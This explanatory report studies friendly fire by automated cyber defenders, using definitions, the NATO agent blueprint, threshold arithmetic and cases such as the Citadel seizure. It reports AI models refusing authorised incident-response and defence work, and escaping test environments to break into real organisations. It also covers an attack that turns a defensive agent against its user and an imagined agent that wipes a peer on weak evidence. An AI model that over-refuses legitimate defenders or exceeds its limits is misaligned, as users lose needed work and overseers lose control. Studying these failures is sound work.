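# Friendly fire between automated defenders in shared digital environments

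## What counts as friendly fire between automated defenders

Friendly fire is harm that a defender does to its own side or to a bystander while trying to stop an enemy. An automated defender is software that detects a suspected threat and acts against it without waiting for a person. It may block a network address, delete a message, halt a trade or refuse a request made to an AI model. Some of what it stops turns out to be harmless, and some belongs to its own side.

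In a hypothetical case from the research literature, a company pays a hosting firm to run its website and email. An intruder breaks into the hosting firm's machines and uses them to attack the company's own network. An administrator at the company looks up the addresses the attack is coming from and blocks them. This stops the attack, but it also cuts employees off from the website and email, which use the same addresses. The administrator read the evidence correctly. A program with the rule "block whatever attacks us" would have done the same thing faster.

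### Harm to systems and harm to the work they do

Two early definitions of cyber friendly fire came from people connected with a workshop on the problem, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory hosted in Colorado Springs in February 2009. *Towards a Research Agenda for Cyber Friendly Fire* (Greitzer, Clements and colleagues, 2009), written for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, gives one of them. It defines cyber friendly fire as intentional action, offensive or defensive, that aims to protect computer systems from an enemy or to attack the enemy's, but ends up "inhibiting, damaging or destroying friendly infrastructure or operations".

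Not everyone at the workshop wanted the definition to include defence. Kamal Jabbour, an Air Force scientist, gave the example of a new coating that hides aircraft from radar but disrupts the airflow over some of them, causing them to crash. That is a design flaw, not friendly fire. Greitzer and colleagues responded with the example of an aircraft that drops flares to deflect an enemy attack, and another friendly plane sucks them into its engine. The crew didn't intend the flares to hurt anyone, but this still looks like friendly fire because they released them during a fight. This argument, or one like it, seems to have been accepted, since the definition that Jabbour and his colleague Dee Andrews published in Air Force Space Command's *High Frontier* (2011) covered defences as well as weapons.

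Andrews and Jabbour's definition is also narrower in the harm it covers. They adapted the US Army's wording for fratricide and counted only "unforeseen and unintentional damage to friendly cyber systems". It is not clear that the hosting case meets this definition, because the website and mail server were running and the firewall worked as the administrator had configured it. The harm was that employees could not work. Greitzer's phrase "infrastructure or operations" already covered harm of that kind. *Cyber Friendly Fire* (2011), a later report from the same laboratory, made it the only test, requiring that the action unintentionally harm "the mission effectiveness of friendly or neutral forces".

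The mission wording suits automated defenders better because much of their work is denying access, which doesn't break any machines. It also covers neutrals, which both earlier definitions left out. In this report, a friend is a system or person working for the same side as the defender or with its permission, such as the company's mail server or a hired security tester. A neutral is harmless but allied with nobody, such as another customer of the same hosting firm whose shop shares a blocked address. Public networks contain many neutrals, though a military network may contain few.

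The AI Now Institute used the title "Friendly Fire" in July 2026 for a different problem, an attack that hides instructions in code to turn the defensive AI agent inspecting it against its own user.

### Accepted harm and plain mistakes

Friendly fire in this sense needs a deliberate protective action and a harm that nobody intended. Three more hypothetical cases test those conditions.

In one case, a company runs its online shop on web software with a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The vendor issues a patch, the company installs it at once, and the patch makes customers' transactions fail. This counts as friendly fire because the company acted to protect itself and unintentionally hurt its own sales. The case is close to Jabbour's aircraft coating, which doesn't count, but differs because the company was responding to attacks under way.

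Another company discovers an intruder copying its customer database and cuts its own internet connection. Its administrators know that customers cannot reach the company until it reconnects, but they judge this better than losing the rest of the data. This is not friendly fire, because they foresaw the harm and chose it. It is also not friendly fire when an administrator, hurrying to block hostile traffic, mistypes a firewall rule and disrupts the company's web servers. This is a slip, because the rule that went live was not the one the administrator had decided on.

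Harm that an operator knowingly accepts is a difficult borderline case. It recurs with address blocking, trading halts and the misuse filters of AI models, where an operator may set a rule knowing that it will hit some harmless parties, but not which ones. The operator has accepted this harm in advance, but a customer whose message vanishes sees it as a mistake, and the operator would probably agree if shown that message. "Collateral damage" is a broader term for harm to bystanders from an action aimed at someone else, whether or not anybody foresaw it, so it is safer to use when nobody can tell what the operator expected.

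Greitzer and colleagues describe a borderline case at the Pacific Northwest laboratory, which began recording a huge number of break-in attempts from a state university. Its administrators asked the university for the cause but got no ready answer, and as the problem grew they blocked all traffic from the university. They must have expected to inconvenience somebody, but only later did they learn that the block had disrupted a research project the laboratory's own scientists were running with the university. The administrators chose the block deliberately but had not considered the harm to the project, so that part of the harm counts as friendly fire.

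Andrews and Jabbour did not always follow their own criteria. One of their unclassified examples is the crash of a Global Hawk drone in March 1999, after it picked up a test signal for flight termination from a range in Nevada. Nobody had aimed that signal at a threat, so it was not a protective action, and they called the crash only "arguably" a cyber mishap. A better example is the patch that a Federal Aviation Administration technician installed in 2009, after which a large part of the air traffic control system in the eastern United States went down for hours, although Andrews and Jabbour only supposed that the patch had a defensive purpose.

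Better evidence was hard to find. Andrews and Jabbour wrote that most military incidents were highly classified and that there was no system for reporting them, and therefore no database. They could cite a fratricide rate of 10 to 15 percent for combat in most twentieth-century conflicts, but had no comparable figure for computers.

### Where a defender goes wrong

Any defender, human or automated, has to observe, classify what it observes, choose a response, carry it out, and learn from the result. Friendly fire can begin at any of these five steps, and the fix depends on which one, since a better detector won't correct a fault in the response.

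Observation fails when a defender misinterprets its data. In March 2008, a software update on a computer in the Hatch nuclear plant's business network reset some values, which in turn reset values on the plant's control system. The reactor's safety system treated the reset values as a real fault and shut the plant down for 48 hours. Greitzer and colleagues include this among their cases. Strictly, it was not friendly fire because there was no attacker, but an automated network defender can make the same error. It often has to rely on an address, and in the hosting case the intruder, the website and the mail server all shared one set of addresses.

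The characteristic error of classification is the false positive, a harmless item that a detector marks as a threat. How many of a detector's alarms are false depends on its accuracy and on the base rate, the share of all observed items that are threats. Where threats are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Friendly fire differs from a false positive because it can happen even when the detection is correct. In the hosting case and the university case, the attack was real and the defenders had correctly identified its source.

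In both cases, the mistake was the choice of response. Greitzer and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which an attacker breaks into four computers by the same method and the defenders switch each one off. If the computer handles payroll, people do not get paid. If it books federal travel, employees stay at home or pay their own fares. If it controls part of a power grid, the operator may face fines of a million dollars a day, and if it runs life support in a hospital, a patient may die. The travel example resembles a real event that affected thousands of employees. Analysts later found that the system held no sensitive data and should have stayed connected.

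Friendly fire can also occur when a defender correctly detects a threat and chooses a proportionate response but carries it out badly. The Pacific Northwest laboratory evaluated a tool that automatically disabled the port on a network switch (the socket through which a device connects) when malicious traffic came from it. The tool usually worked, but sometimes the switch's management software failed. The tool then disabled a port on the next switch up that carried the traffic, which cut off every device on the switch below. In one instance, this would have taken a whole building offline.

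Errors in learning are harder to notice. When a defender blocks a friendly system, the traffic stops, just as it does when the defender blocks an attacker. Unless someone complains and the complaint is fed back into the software, the error is recorded as a success.

### The NATO design for an autonomous agent

A NATO research group set up in 2016 worked out what a defender would need in order to do all of this alone. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) presents the result, a common blueprint from which member countries could build compatible agents. The blueprint is meant for a single military vehicle, ship or drone that already has hostile software on its computers and whose radio the enemy is jamming. There is no security expert on board and no reliable way to reach one, so a program on the vehicle has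 to find the hostile software and destroy it.

The blueprint gives the agent five functions:

- Sensing and world state identification, which covers both observing and classifying. The agent compares its current readings with patterns it has learned and flags a problem.
- Planning and action selection. The agent draws up possible responses, then trims them to fit its goals and the technical constraints.
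- Action execution. The agent carries out the plan and monitors whether each action was completed and whether the surroundings changed as expected. If not, it adjusts.
- Collaboration and negotiation with other agents, a command post or a human operator.
- Learning, from the agent's own experience.

Collaboration has no counterpart among the five steps above, but it may be the most important function for preventing friendly fire because it could let an agent find out that a suspicious program nearby is an ally. Agents often have to work without it, since messages can reveal their presence to the enemy and jamming may block the messages.

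Kott and colleagues accept that an agent may "break" the friendly computer it protects, disable important software or delete important data. Developers can reduce this risk but not rule it out, and commanders have to weigh it against the death or destruction that the enemy might cause if the agent did nothing. As a safeguard, the agent may take destructive action only under rules of engagement, and only on the computer where it resides.

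An appendix describes 28 seconds of imagined combat involving one agent, Blue-17, which guards a single device, perhaps a phone. Two peers, Blue-19 and Blue-23, guard others nearby. A hostile program gets into Blue-17's device, and within a fraction of a second Blue-17 detects suspicious activity and asks its command post for instructions. It gets no answer, so at three seconds it asks its peers, who don't answer either. At twelve seconds it acts alone. Because its confidence in the detection is low, it first isolates the intruder in a decoy environment and observes what it does. At twenty-three seconds, a late reply arrives from Blue-23, but its cryptographic signature, a code meant to prove who sent it, fails the check. Blue-17 concludes that Blue-23 may be compromised. Five seconds later, Blue-17 has quarantined or destroyed Blue-23's code and replaced it with a fresh copy of itself.

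In the story, Blue-23 really has been compromised, but only because the writers decided so. Nothing Blue-17 observed establishes it. A genuine message would fail the same check if jamming had garbled it or the enemy had altered it on the way, and Blue-17 would then have wiped out a healthy ally. Since a working copy takes over, the loss would be limited to what Blue-23 had learned and was in the middle of doing. Oddly, Blue-17 seeks a second opinion before acting against the enemy program but not before acting against its peer. Blue-23 also runs on another device, where the main text of the blueprint forbids destructive action.

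The remedies discussed in the appendix include having the agent defer to a human analyst when its confidence is low or moderate, and requiring several devices to approve before an agent copies itself to a new one. Such a vote would have added a check after the bad signature and before the overwriting, provided the other devices' messages could get through.

Another appendix shows how the learning function could easily go wrong. It sketches an agent that manages decoy servers in a data centre and learns from a reward with three parts. The reward rises with the share of attacks that hit decoys instead of real servers, the computing resources that the agent's actions free up, and the ratio of justified to unjustified calls for help. The agent can quarantine files and, in one version, stop real servers. No part of the reward falls when a legitimate user loses a file or a server. Stopping a real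 server would even free up resources and so raise the reward. The sketch is a deliberately simple proof of concept, but leaving out a penalty for harm to legitimate users is what produces friendly fire.

In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) returned to the risk and again conceded that nobody can fully eliminate it. He doubts that a human supervisor who can step in would help. He compares the supervisor to a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian appears. The passenger is out of practice and will probably do worse than the car. A human is even less likely to do better in computer defence, because events are so short and there is so much data. He argues that people should instead shape the agent beforehand, through its goals, training examples and tests, and correct it after a fight rather than during one. This is persuasive for a drone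 under attack, but less so for an office network, where a wrongly blocked mail server does its harm over hours and somebody has time to notice.

### How far such agents were in use in 2026

Simple automated defenders are not new. Kott notes that ordinary security tools already stop suspicious connections and quarantine suspected malware. But they rarely plan multi-step responses and weigh the side effects. When the NATO group published its blueprint, it knew of no agent that could do everything the blueprint required.

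By the autumn of 2026 the US Army was moving in that direction. In April its cyber command had set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents for jobs such as network analyst. According to Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, the task force trains the agents in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and has gradually let them work inside the Army's own network while people check and retrain them. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that so far none had strayed. This is the command's own account, and it does not establish whether any of these agents can block or delete something before a person has looked at it.

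Project Griffin, an Army pilot, comes closer to an automated defender in the full sense. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a planned system of agents that would read the Army's network sensors and take defensive actions automatically. These actions include changing firewalls and patching vulnerabilities, according to *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (SC Media, 2026). The same measures did the damage in the hosting and broken shop cases. The Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology in late October, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, spoke of agents that respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

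In its requirements for the system, the Army treats friendly fire as something to expect. The agents must tell real threats from false positives and record every action. Administrators must be able to set the level of confidence required for each kind of response, halt pending actions within seconds, and undo what the agents have done. Undoing an action works well enough for removing a firewall rule, but it does less to repair the effects of an order failing to arrive while the rule was in force.

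## Deciding when to act and how hard

The US Army wants the administrators of its planned agents to set how confident an agent must be before it takes each kind of action. To choose that level sensibly, an administrator needs to know how likely an alarm is to be real and how the harm of acting against a friendly defender compares with the harm of letting an attacker continue, both of which are easy to misjudge.

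### How likely an alarm is to be real

Suppose a company's network carries a million sessions a day, where a session is one continuous exchange between a user or program and a service. One hundred of the sessions are malicious. The company's detector catches 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it would flag about 99 malicious sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the sessions it flags would be attacks.

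The detector flags 99 of the 100 malicious sessions, but it also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms, or 9%, are real.

The same calculation works for any detector. Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false-positive rate f. Out of all sessions, a share b × d is malicious and sets off an alarm, while a share (1 − b) × f is harmless and sets off an alarm anyway. The probability p that an alarm is real is therefore:

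p = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy alone and ignore b. Axelsson (2000) applied this to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small installation that records a million log entries and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in about ten entries. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real.

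The detection rate matters much less than the false-positive rate. If Axelsson's detector caught 70% of intrusions instead of all of them, with the false-positive rate still at 1 in 100,000, the share of alarms that are real would fall only from 66% to 58%. Nearly everything a detector examines is harmless, so that share depends mostly on how often the detector flags harmless items.

Studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting a device once half its alarms are false, and Axelsson expected security officers to start ignoring such alarms too. The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. This leads a person to miss real attacks, but an automated defender keeps responding to every alarm and so acts against harmless users.

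Base rates also change. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because log entries would grow faster than intrusions. In 2026 intrusions may have been catching up. That year the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded to numerous break-ins by attackers using AI agents, and its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) warns that such tools let attackers target more organisations and try more routes into each. If the company's malicious sessions rose from 100 to 10,000 in a million, 91% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A confidence setting that suited the quiet period would then be far too cautious, and one chosen during the attack would make the defender act against many harmless sessions once the attack was over.

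### When acting does more good than harm

Whether 9% is high enough to act on depends on the action. Let L_M be the harm that an action prevents when it hits an attacker, and L_F the harm it does when it hits a friend or neutral. On average, acting on an alarm prevents p × L_M and inflicts (1 − p) × L_F. It is worth acting when the harm prevented is larger:

p × L_M > (1 − p) × L_F

Solving for p gives the threshold:

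p > L_F / (L_F + L_M)

If hitting a friend is as bad as letting an attacker continue, the defender should act when an attack is more likely than not. If hitting a friend is four times as bad, the defender should wait until it is 80% sure of an attack.

Suppose that isolating a friend, which means cutting its machine off from the network, does 5 units of harm, and isolating an attacker prevents 20. The threshold for isolation is then a 5/25, or 20%, chance that the target is an attacker. For the company's alarms that chance is only about 9%, so each isolation would have an expected value of 0.09 × 20 − 0.91 × 5, or about −2.8. Over a day's alarms, the company would prevent about 2,000 units of harm and inflict 5,000.

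Throttling, which slows a machine's traffic without stopping it, might do only 0.5 units of harm to a friend but prevent 12 units of harm from an attacker. It is therefore worthwhile when the probability that a session is an attacker's exceeds 4%. At 9%, its expected value is 0.09 × 12 − 0.91 × 0.5, or about +0.6, so the company should throttle every session its detector flags.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on throttling being a real obstacle to the attacker. Throttling would hinder somebody copying a large database, which takes time, but would do little to hinder somebody stealing a short file of passwords. If it prevented only 3 units of harm, the threshold for using it would rise to 14% and the company would do better to leave the sessions alone.

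A defender that can use either throttling or isolation has to decide when to switch from throttling to isolation. Isolation prevents 8 more units of harm than throttling if the session is an attack, and inflicts 4.5 more if it is not. With those differences, the same formula gives a threshold of 4.5/12.5, or 36%.

| Probability that the alarm is real | Best response in the example |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | Record it and do nothing else |
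| 4% to 36% | Throttle |
| Above 36% | Isolate |

The move to isolation comes at 36%. Between 20% and 36%, isolation is better than doing nothing, but throttling is better still. A designer who worked out a separate threshold for each response would isolate machines too early, at 20%.

A mild response also leaves time to collect more evidence. Acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from this same dilemma and proposes waiting-time policies as a way out. Waiting can be very valuable. Suppose that the company throttles a flagged session and runs another check, which catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. If the check's errors are independent of the detector's, both will flag about 89 attacks and 10 harmless sessions. The probability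 that a session flagged by both is an attack is 90%, up from 9% with the detector alone, which clearly justifies isolation.

L_F and L_M are hard to estimate. A detector rarely has data showing whether the machine it would isolate is a payroll server or a spare laptop, and much of the harm from a mistake may fall on people the operator never hears from. If an operator counts only its own losses, it will put the harm to a stranger at zero, and the formula will favor blocking on the slightest suspicion. L_M is easy to overestimate because it should include only the harm that the action can still prevent, which may be very little once a thief has copied the database.

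### Several defenders that can each block

A session may pass through a firewall, a cloud provider's abuse filter and the security software on the receiving machine, any of which can stop it. If there are twenty such defenders, each wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless sessions, and their errors are independent, then the chance that at least one blocks a given harmless session is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. Out of a million harmless sessions, they would block about 19,800, compared with 1,000 for a single defender.

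The company gains almost no protection from the extra defenders, because a single defender already stopped 99 of the 100 attacks. Only about one in 200 blocked sessions would now be malicious. Yet each of the twenty operators could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and nobody would record the total.

Real defenders' errors are probably not independent, since many defenders share a supplier, a blocklist or training data. If all twenty made the same mistakes, the share of harmless sessions blocked would fall back to 0.1%. But all twenty would block each of those sessions, so the user could not get through by another route, and removing one block would not help. The same users would also tend to be blocked repeatedly. An average of 0.1% could mean that every user loses one session in a thousand, or that one user in a thousand cannot use the service at all.

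Correlated errors matter most where a defender needs another's agreement before it acts, because two matching alarms are strong evidence only if the detectors were unlikely to make the same mistake. If two defenders with independent errors must both flag a session, they block 98 of the 100 attacks and only one harmless session in the million, so about 99% of their blocks are correct. If the second defender instead repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, they block about 100 harmless sessions, and half their blocks are wrong. If it repeats all of them, only 9% of blocks are correct, the same as with one defender.

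### Limits on automatic action

Even with good thresholds, automated defenders will sometimes act against friendly systems, but designers can limit the harm. One objection is that any limit on the defender also helps the attacker, and this objection has become stronger. CISA found that attackers with AI agents use the same methods as before but work faster and on a larger scale. Within days, the agency called for quicker containment, tighter access controls and advance authorization, according to Eddy (2026) in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

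One limit is an expiry time, such as an hour, which reduces the harm of blocking a friend even if nobody notices the mistake. An automated attacker can try again as soon as the block ends, but this would set off the detector again. A repeat alarm is strong evidence of an attack only if a harmless session is unlikely to cause one. If a harmless session had only a 0.1% chance of setting off the detector each time, a repeat alarm would raise the probability of an attack from 9% to 99%, and the defender could safely impose a much longer block. But many friends set off a detector through something they do routinely, such as a nightly backup. They will set it off again the next day, and a defender that lengthens the block each time will shut them out for longer and longer. It would be safer to require a different kind of evidence before imposing a long block.

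A cap on how many machines or accounts one defender may disable in an hour limits the damage when a detector breaks, for example after a faulty update, and starts flagging everything. It does not improve the decisions of a working detector. If the company's defender had to stop after 100 isolations, it would spare about 900 harmless sessions but also let about 90 attacks continue. A fast-spreading attack also produces a flood of alarms, so the defender cannot tell from the number of alarms alone whether the detector has broken or an attack is spreading. An attacker might also cause false alarms on purpose to use up the allowance. One answer is to cap only the severe actions. When the defender reaches the cap, it calls a person and continues throttling in the meantime.

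Operators can also list protected assets that a defender may not disable by itself. If isolating a hospital's life-support controller would do 500 units of harm and prevent 20, the threshold is 96%, which few alarms will reach. But machines that the defender may not touch would be attractive targets, and losing a critical machine to an attacker is often as dangerous as switching it off. If an intruder in the controller could also do 500 units of harm, the threshold drops to 50%, and a blanket exemption would be a mistake. It would usually be better to allow actions that preserve the machine's function, such as cutting its connection to the internet but not to the ward.

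The objection about speed is most serious for human approval. Kott wants agents that can respond within seconds or less, and expects them to fall back on simple "condition-action" rules when there is no time to plan. The number of alarms is also an obstacle. At ten minutes per alarm, checking the company's 1,099 alarms from a single day would take 23 people eight hours. They would find nothing nine times out of ten, and if Axelsson is right about operators, they would soon stop looking carefully.

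For a few severe actions, though, asking a reviewer can be worth the delay. Suppose the reviewer always decides correctly, but the attack continues during the review. If an alarm is 9% likely to be real, waiting is better than throttling immediately as long as isolation after the review would still prevent about 7 of the original 20 units of harm. The defender can also throttle first and then ask, which slows the attack during the review. Neither approach helps against an attack that is over in seconds. For those attacks, people have to decide in advance what the defender may do, which is presumably what CISA meant by advance authorization.

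Most of the objection doesn't apply to fast undo, because it doesn't slow the first response. In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, including CISA, made a similar recommendation for AI agents in general, ranking reversibility and containment above efficiency. But a product may be much quicker to impose a restriction than to lift it. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, encountered this problem with Microsoft Defender XDR, a leading commercial security product. They built a laboratory network of eight machines and repeatedly attacked it with NodeZero, a program for authorised test attacks that their employer sells. They left Defender's automatic response at its default setting, full automation.

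Alerts left over from earlier tests raised Defender's risk rating for the machines, and it began to cut later tests short by isolating machines, containing user accounts and stopping NodeZero's actions. Several tests in a row produced almost no data. Prinos and Brush could write a script to clear the old alerts and release the isolated machines, but they had to release the contained users by hand in Microsoft's web portal. This is a small nuisance in a laboratory, but in a large company, a brief mistake could lead to a day's lost work if the defender contains accounts automatically and a person has to release each one. The leftover alerts also show another way errors can be correlated, because one day's false alarms can make a defender treat the same machines more harshly the next day.

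### Error rates of deployed products

It is hard to find out how often automatic response hits the wrong target in ordinary use, because vendors and operators do not appear to have published measured false-positive or reversal rates for 2025 or 2026. Prinos and Brush cite an earlier test of eleven commercial products by Karantzas and Patsakis, who had already said that researchers badly needed to measure false positives and response times in real attacks.

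The closest figure is for alerts, not actions. Yang and colleagues studied four years of alert logs from security operations centres, where analysts monitor networks. The analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of them, or about 2 to 13 a day, related to true attacks. At that rate, acting on every alert would be worthwhile only if stopping an attacker did about 10,000 times as much good as acting against a friendly system did harm. Recording an alert might be harmless enough to meet that condition, but almost any kind of blocking would do too much harm.

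Products filter and combine alerts before they act, so this does not mean that automatic response is wrong 9,999 times in 10,000. Nobody has published what share of the remaining cases are real attacks. A reversal rate would help, but it counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed and reported, and it may also include correct blocks that an administrator lifted after cleaning the machine.

In the meantime, operators can measure their own rate. Microsoft advises customers to start each new rule in audit mode, which records what the rule would have blocked but lets it through. After 30 days, customers make exceptions for the business software the rule would have blocked, then switch on blocking. The new rule provides no protection during that month, though existing rules stay in force. The audit can also miss friendly activity that happens less than once a month, such as year-end accounting.

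### The US agencies' practices of October 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got out of their test environments and broke into the systems of real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the government's response, ten voluntary practices from CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The title of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the government's current term for AI.

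The practices deal with agents that go beyond their instructions. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and that break its operator's limits. An automated defender built on an AI agent could cause one, for example by disabling machines it was never meant to protect. The system that monitors and stops agents is also an automated defender, and it can mistakenly stop an agent that was doing its assigned work.

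To keep agents within bounds, the agencies recommend giving each one only the access its task requires and telling it clearly what the task covers. Where possible, an agent should be able to reach only an allowlist of approved network addresses. This is stricter than a list of protected assets, because a defender can disable a machine that the operator forgot to list as protected but cannot reach one left off the allowlist. The omitted machine is safer from friendly fire but goes undefended.

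NIST, NSA and CISA want operators to stop misbehaving agents by writing a policy that sets out the response to each kind of incident, and having software enforce it. Operators should be able to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, after a near-miss as well as an incident. Setting the policy in advance largely answers the objection about speed, because software carries out decisions that people have already made.

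Acting on near-misses means accepting more false alarms. The threshold rule supports this when stopping a harmless agent does little harm. That is generally true in training and evaluation, the main subject of the practices, where a mistaken stop wastes some time and computing power. The agencies also suggest single-use infrastructure, which an operator can discard without losing anything else. But they say the practices may also apply to agents in everyday use. Stopping one of those halfway through a payroll run could do much more harm, so the same trigger would be harder to justify.

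The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies were doing almost that in their tests because there was too much data for people to read. Johnson reports this as a worry about missed attacks, but the practice could also lead to friendly fire, since several monitors built on similar models might all mistake the same harmless agent for a dangerous one.

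Two of the agencies' other recommendations affect what happens after a mistaken stop. The first is that operators should set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents that affect them. The agencies meant this for the victims of runaway agents, but a customer whom a defender had wrongly blocked could also use it to tell the operator about the mistake. The second is that senior executives, once they know the risks, should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. This seems wise after a real break-in, but after a false alarm it could keep a harmless agent out of action until an executive has time to look at the case.

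## When defensive work looks like an attack

The threshold calculations assume that a detector flags attackers far more often than friends. But some friends do much the same things as attackers. Security analysts collect malware and run it to see what it does, hired testers scan networks for weaknesses, and researchers run servers that infected computers contact for orders. If a detector flags testers as often as intruders, then f equals d in the formula for p, and p is the base rate. If a network's own testers carry out nine in ten of the scans on it, nine in ten alarms about scanning will be false, however good the detector is at recognising a scan.

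Shadowserver, a non-profit that collects data on infected machines, publishes a list of devices that have contacted a sinkhole, a server to which defenders redirect traffic from infected machines. Shadowserver notes that the list should contain only infected systems "or security researchers". A program that blocked every address on the list would therefore also block any researchers on it.

### Researchers' servers in the Citadel seizure

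In June 2013 Microsoft, financial companies and the FBI acted to disrupt Citadel, malware that recorded what people typed and helped criminals steal from bank accounts. Infected computers received commands from servers at particular domain names. With a US court's approval, Microsoft took over more than 4,000 of these domains and pointed them at its own servers, so that the infected computers would connect to those instead of the criminals' servers.

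Some of the domains no longer belonged to criminals. The Swiss project abuse.ch had already sinkholed more than 300 of them, according to Computerworld's *Oops. Microsoft takes down some researchers' servers along with Citadel botnet sites*. Abuse.ch recorded which computers contacted these domains, and Shadowserver alerted the owners of those computers' networks so that the victims could clean their machines. Microsoft's seizure cut off these reports.

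The researcher who runs abuse.ch asked several other sinkhole operators, and each had lost dozens or even hundreds of domains. He estimated that researchers had already sinkholed nearly 1,000 of the 4,000 domains in Microsoft's botnet takedown. *Microsofts botnet take down criticised* (TimW, 2013) also puts the share at 25%. He was an injured party and based his estimate partly on informal conversations, but Microsoft did not dispute it in its published replies.

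A sinkhole and a criminal's control server can have the same domain name and receive the same traffic, but there was a way to tell them apart. According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Angers Security Researchers With Boisterous Botnet Bust*, the researcher had set up a registry for checking whether a domain was already sinkholed. Microsoft had also taken several hundred of abuse.ch's domains a year earlier, in an operation against another botnet.

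People chose the targets, not an automated defender, and Domain Name Wire found the list of domains attached to Microsoft's lawsuit. The people who chose them had time to check the registry, so urgency is a poor excuse. This was friendly fire if they did not realise that researchers were using some of the domains, but accepted harm if they knew and decided that a complete seizure was worth the loss. After the earlier operation, it is hard to believe that nobody at Microsoft saw the risk.

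Microsoft replied that it remained committed to "trustworthy partnership" with researchers. About two weeks after the seizure, Microsoft's *Initial revelations and results of the Citadel botnet operation* reported that at least 2 million computers were free of the criminals' control. Microsoft promised to pass data from its sinkhole to Shadowserver and others as quickly as possible. That would restore much of the help to victims, but researchers would now depend on Microsoft for the data. By 2020 the practice had improved. Shadowserver's *Has the Sun Set on the Necurs Botnet?* describes a court order that let Microsoft seize another botnet's domains but exempted those of legitimate security researchers.

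In the Citadel operation, Microsoft also sent new settings to infected computers without asking their owners, which is how a botnet's operator controls them. Claudio Guarnieri, a researcher and Shadowserver member, told Microsoft not to run code on other people's machines. Microsoft answered that the court had allowed it to do this through control servers in the US, and that the settings let victims reach antivirus websites that Citadel had blocked. Security software on one of those computers could not have detected the court's permission or Microsoft's purpose from the behaviour alone.

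### Incident responders at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI model's misuse filters stopped defenders who were responding to a real attack. OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during one of that summer's escapes from test environments. Its responders had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions and wanted to use AI models to work out what had happened.

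The responders first sent the material to leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. It contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company.

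It is unclear how much harm the refusals did. Cisco Talos, a security research group, writes that the switch delayed the response, but neither it nor Hugging Face says by how much. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to find a substitute because its business is hosting AI models. A hospital under attack might not have the hardware or expertise to run such a model.

Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test their own model before an incident, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more critical. He told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that responders cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get the responders' accounts flagged. His company has an interest in open models, but his complaint does not depend on that interest.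 DeGrazia, who teaches digital forensics, recommends in *When Frontier Models Say No* that responders use local and commercial models together, because commercial restrictions are designed for the average user, not for someone searching through attack logs.

Human responders also had trouble telling harmless code from malicious code. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, describes the problem in an article for SANS, a security training organisation. The intruding models had left behind pieces of test code that the team could not distinguish from rootkits, malware that hides deep in a computer's system, so the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Replacing a healthy machine was better than leaving a compromised one running. AI providers make a similar choice when they refuse a doubtful request, except that the customer bears most of the harm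 from a mistake.

### Refusals in a student defence competition

The Hugging Face case doesn't show how often such refusals happen. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure this. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every student had permission to do the work.

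| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All 2,390 | 12.2% |
| With offensive vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without offensive vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With stated authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
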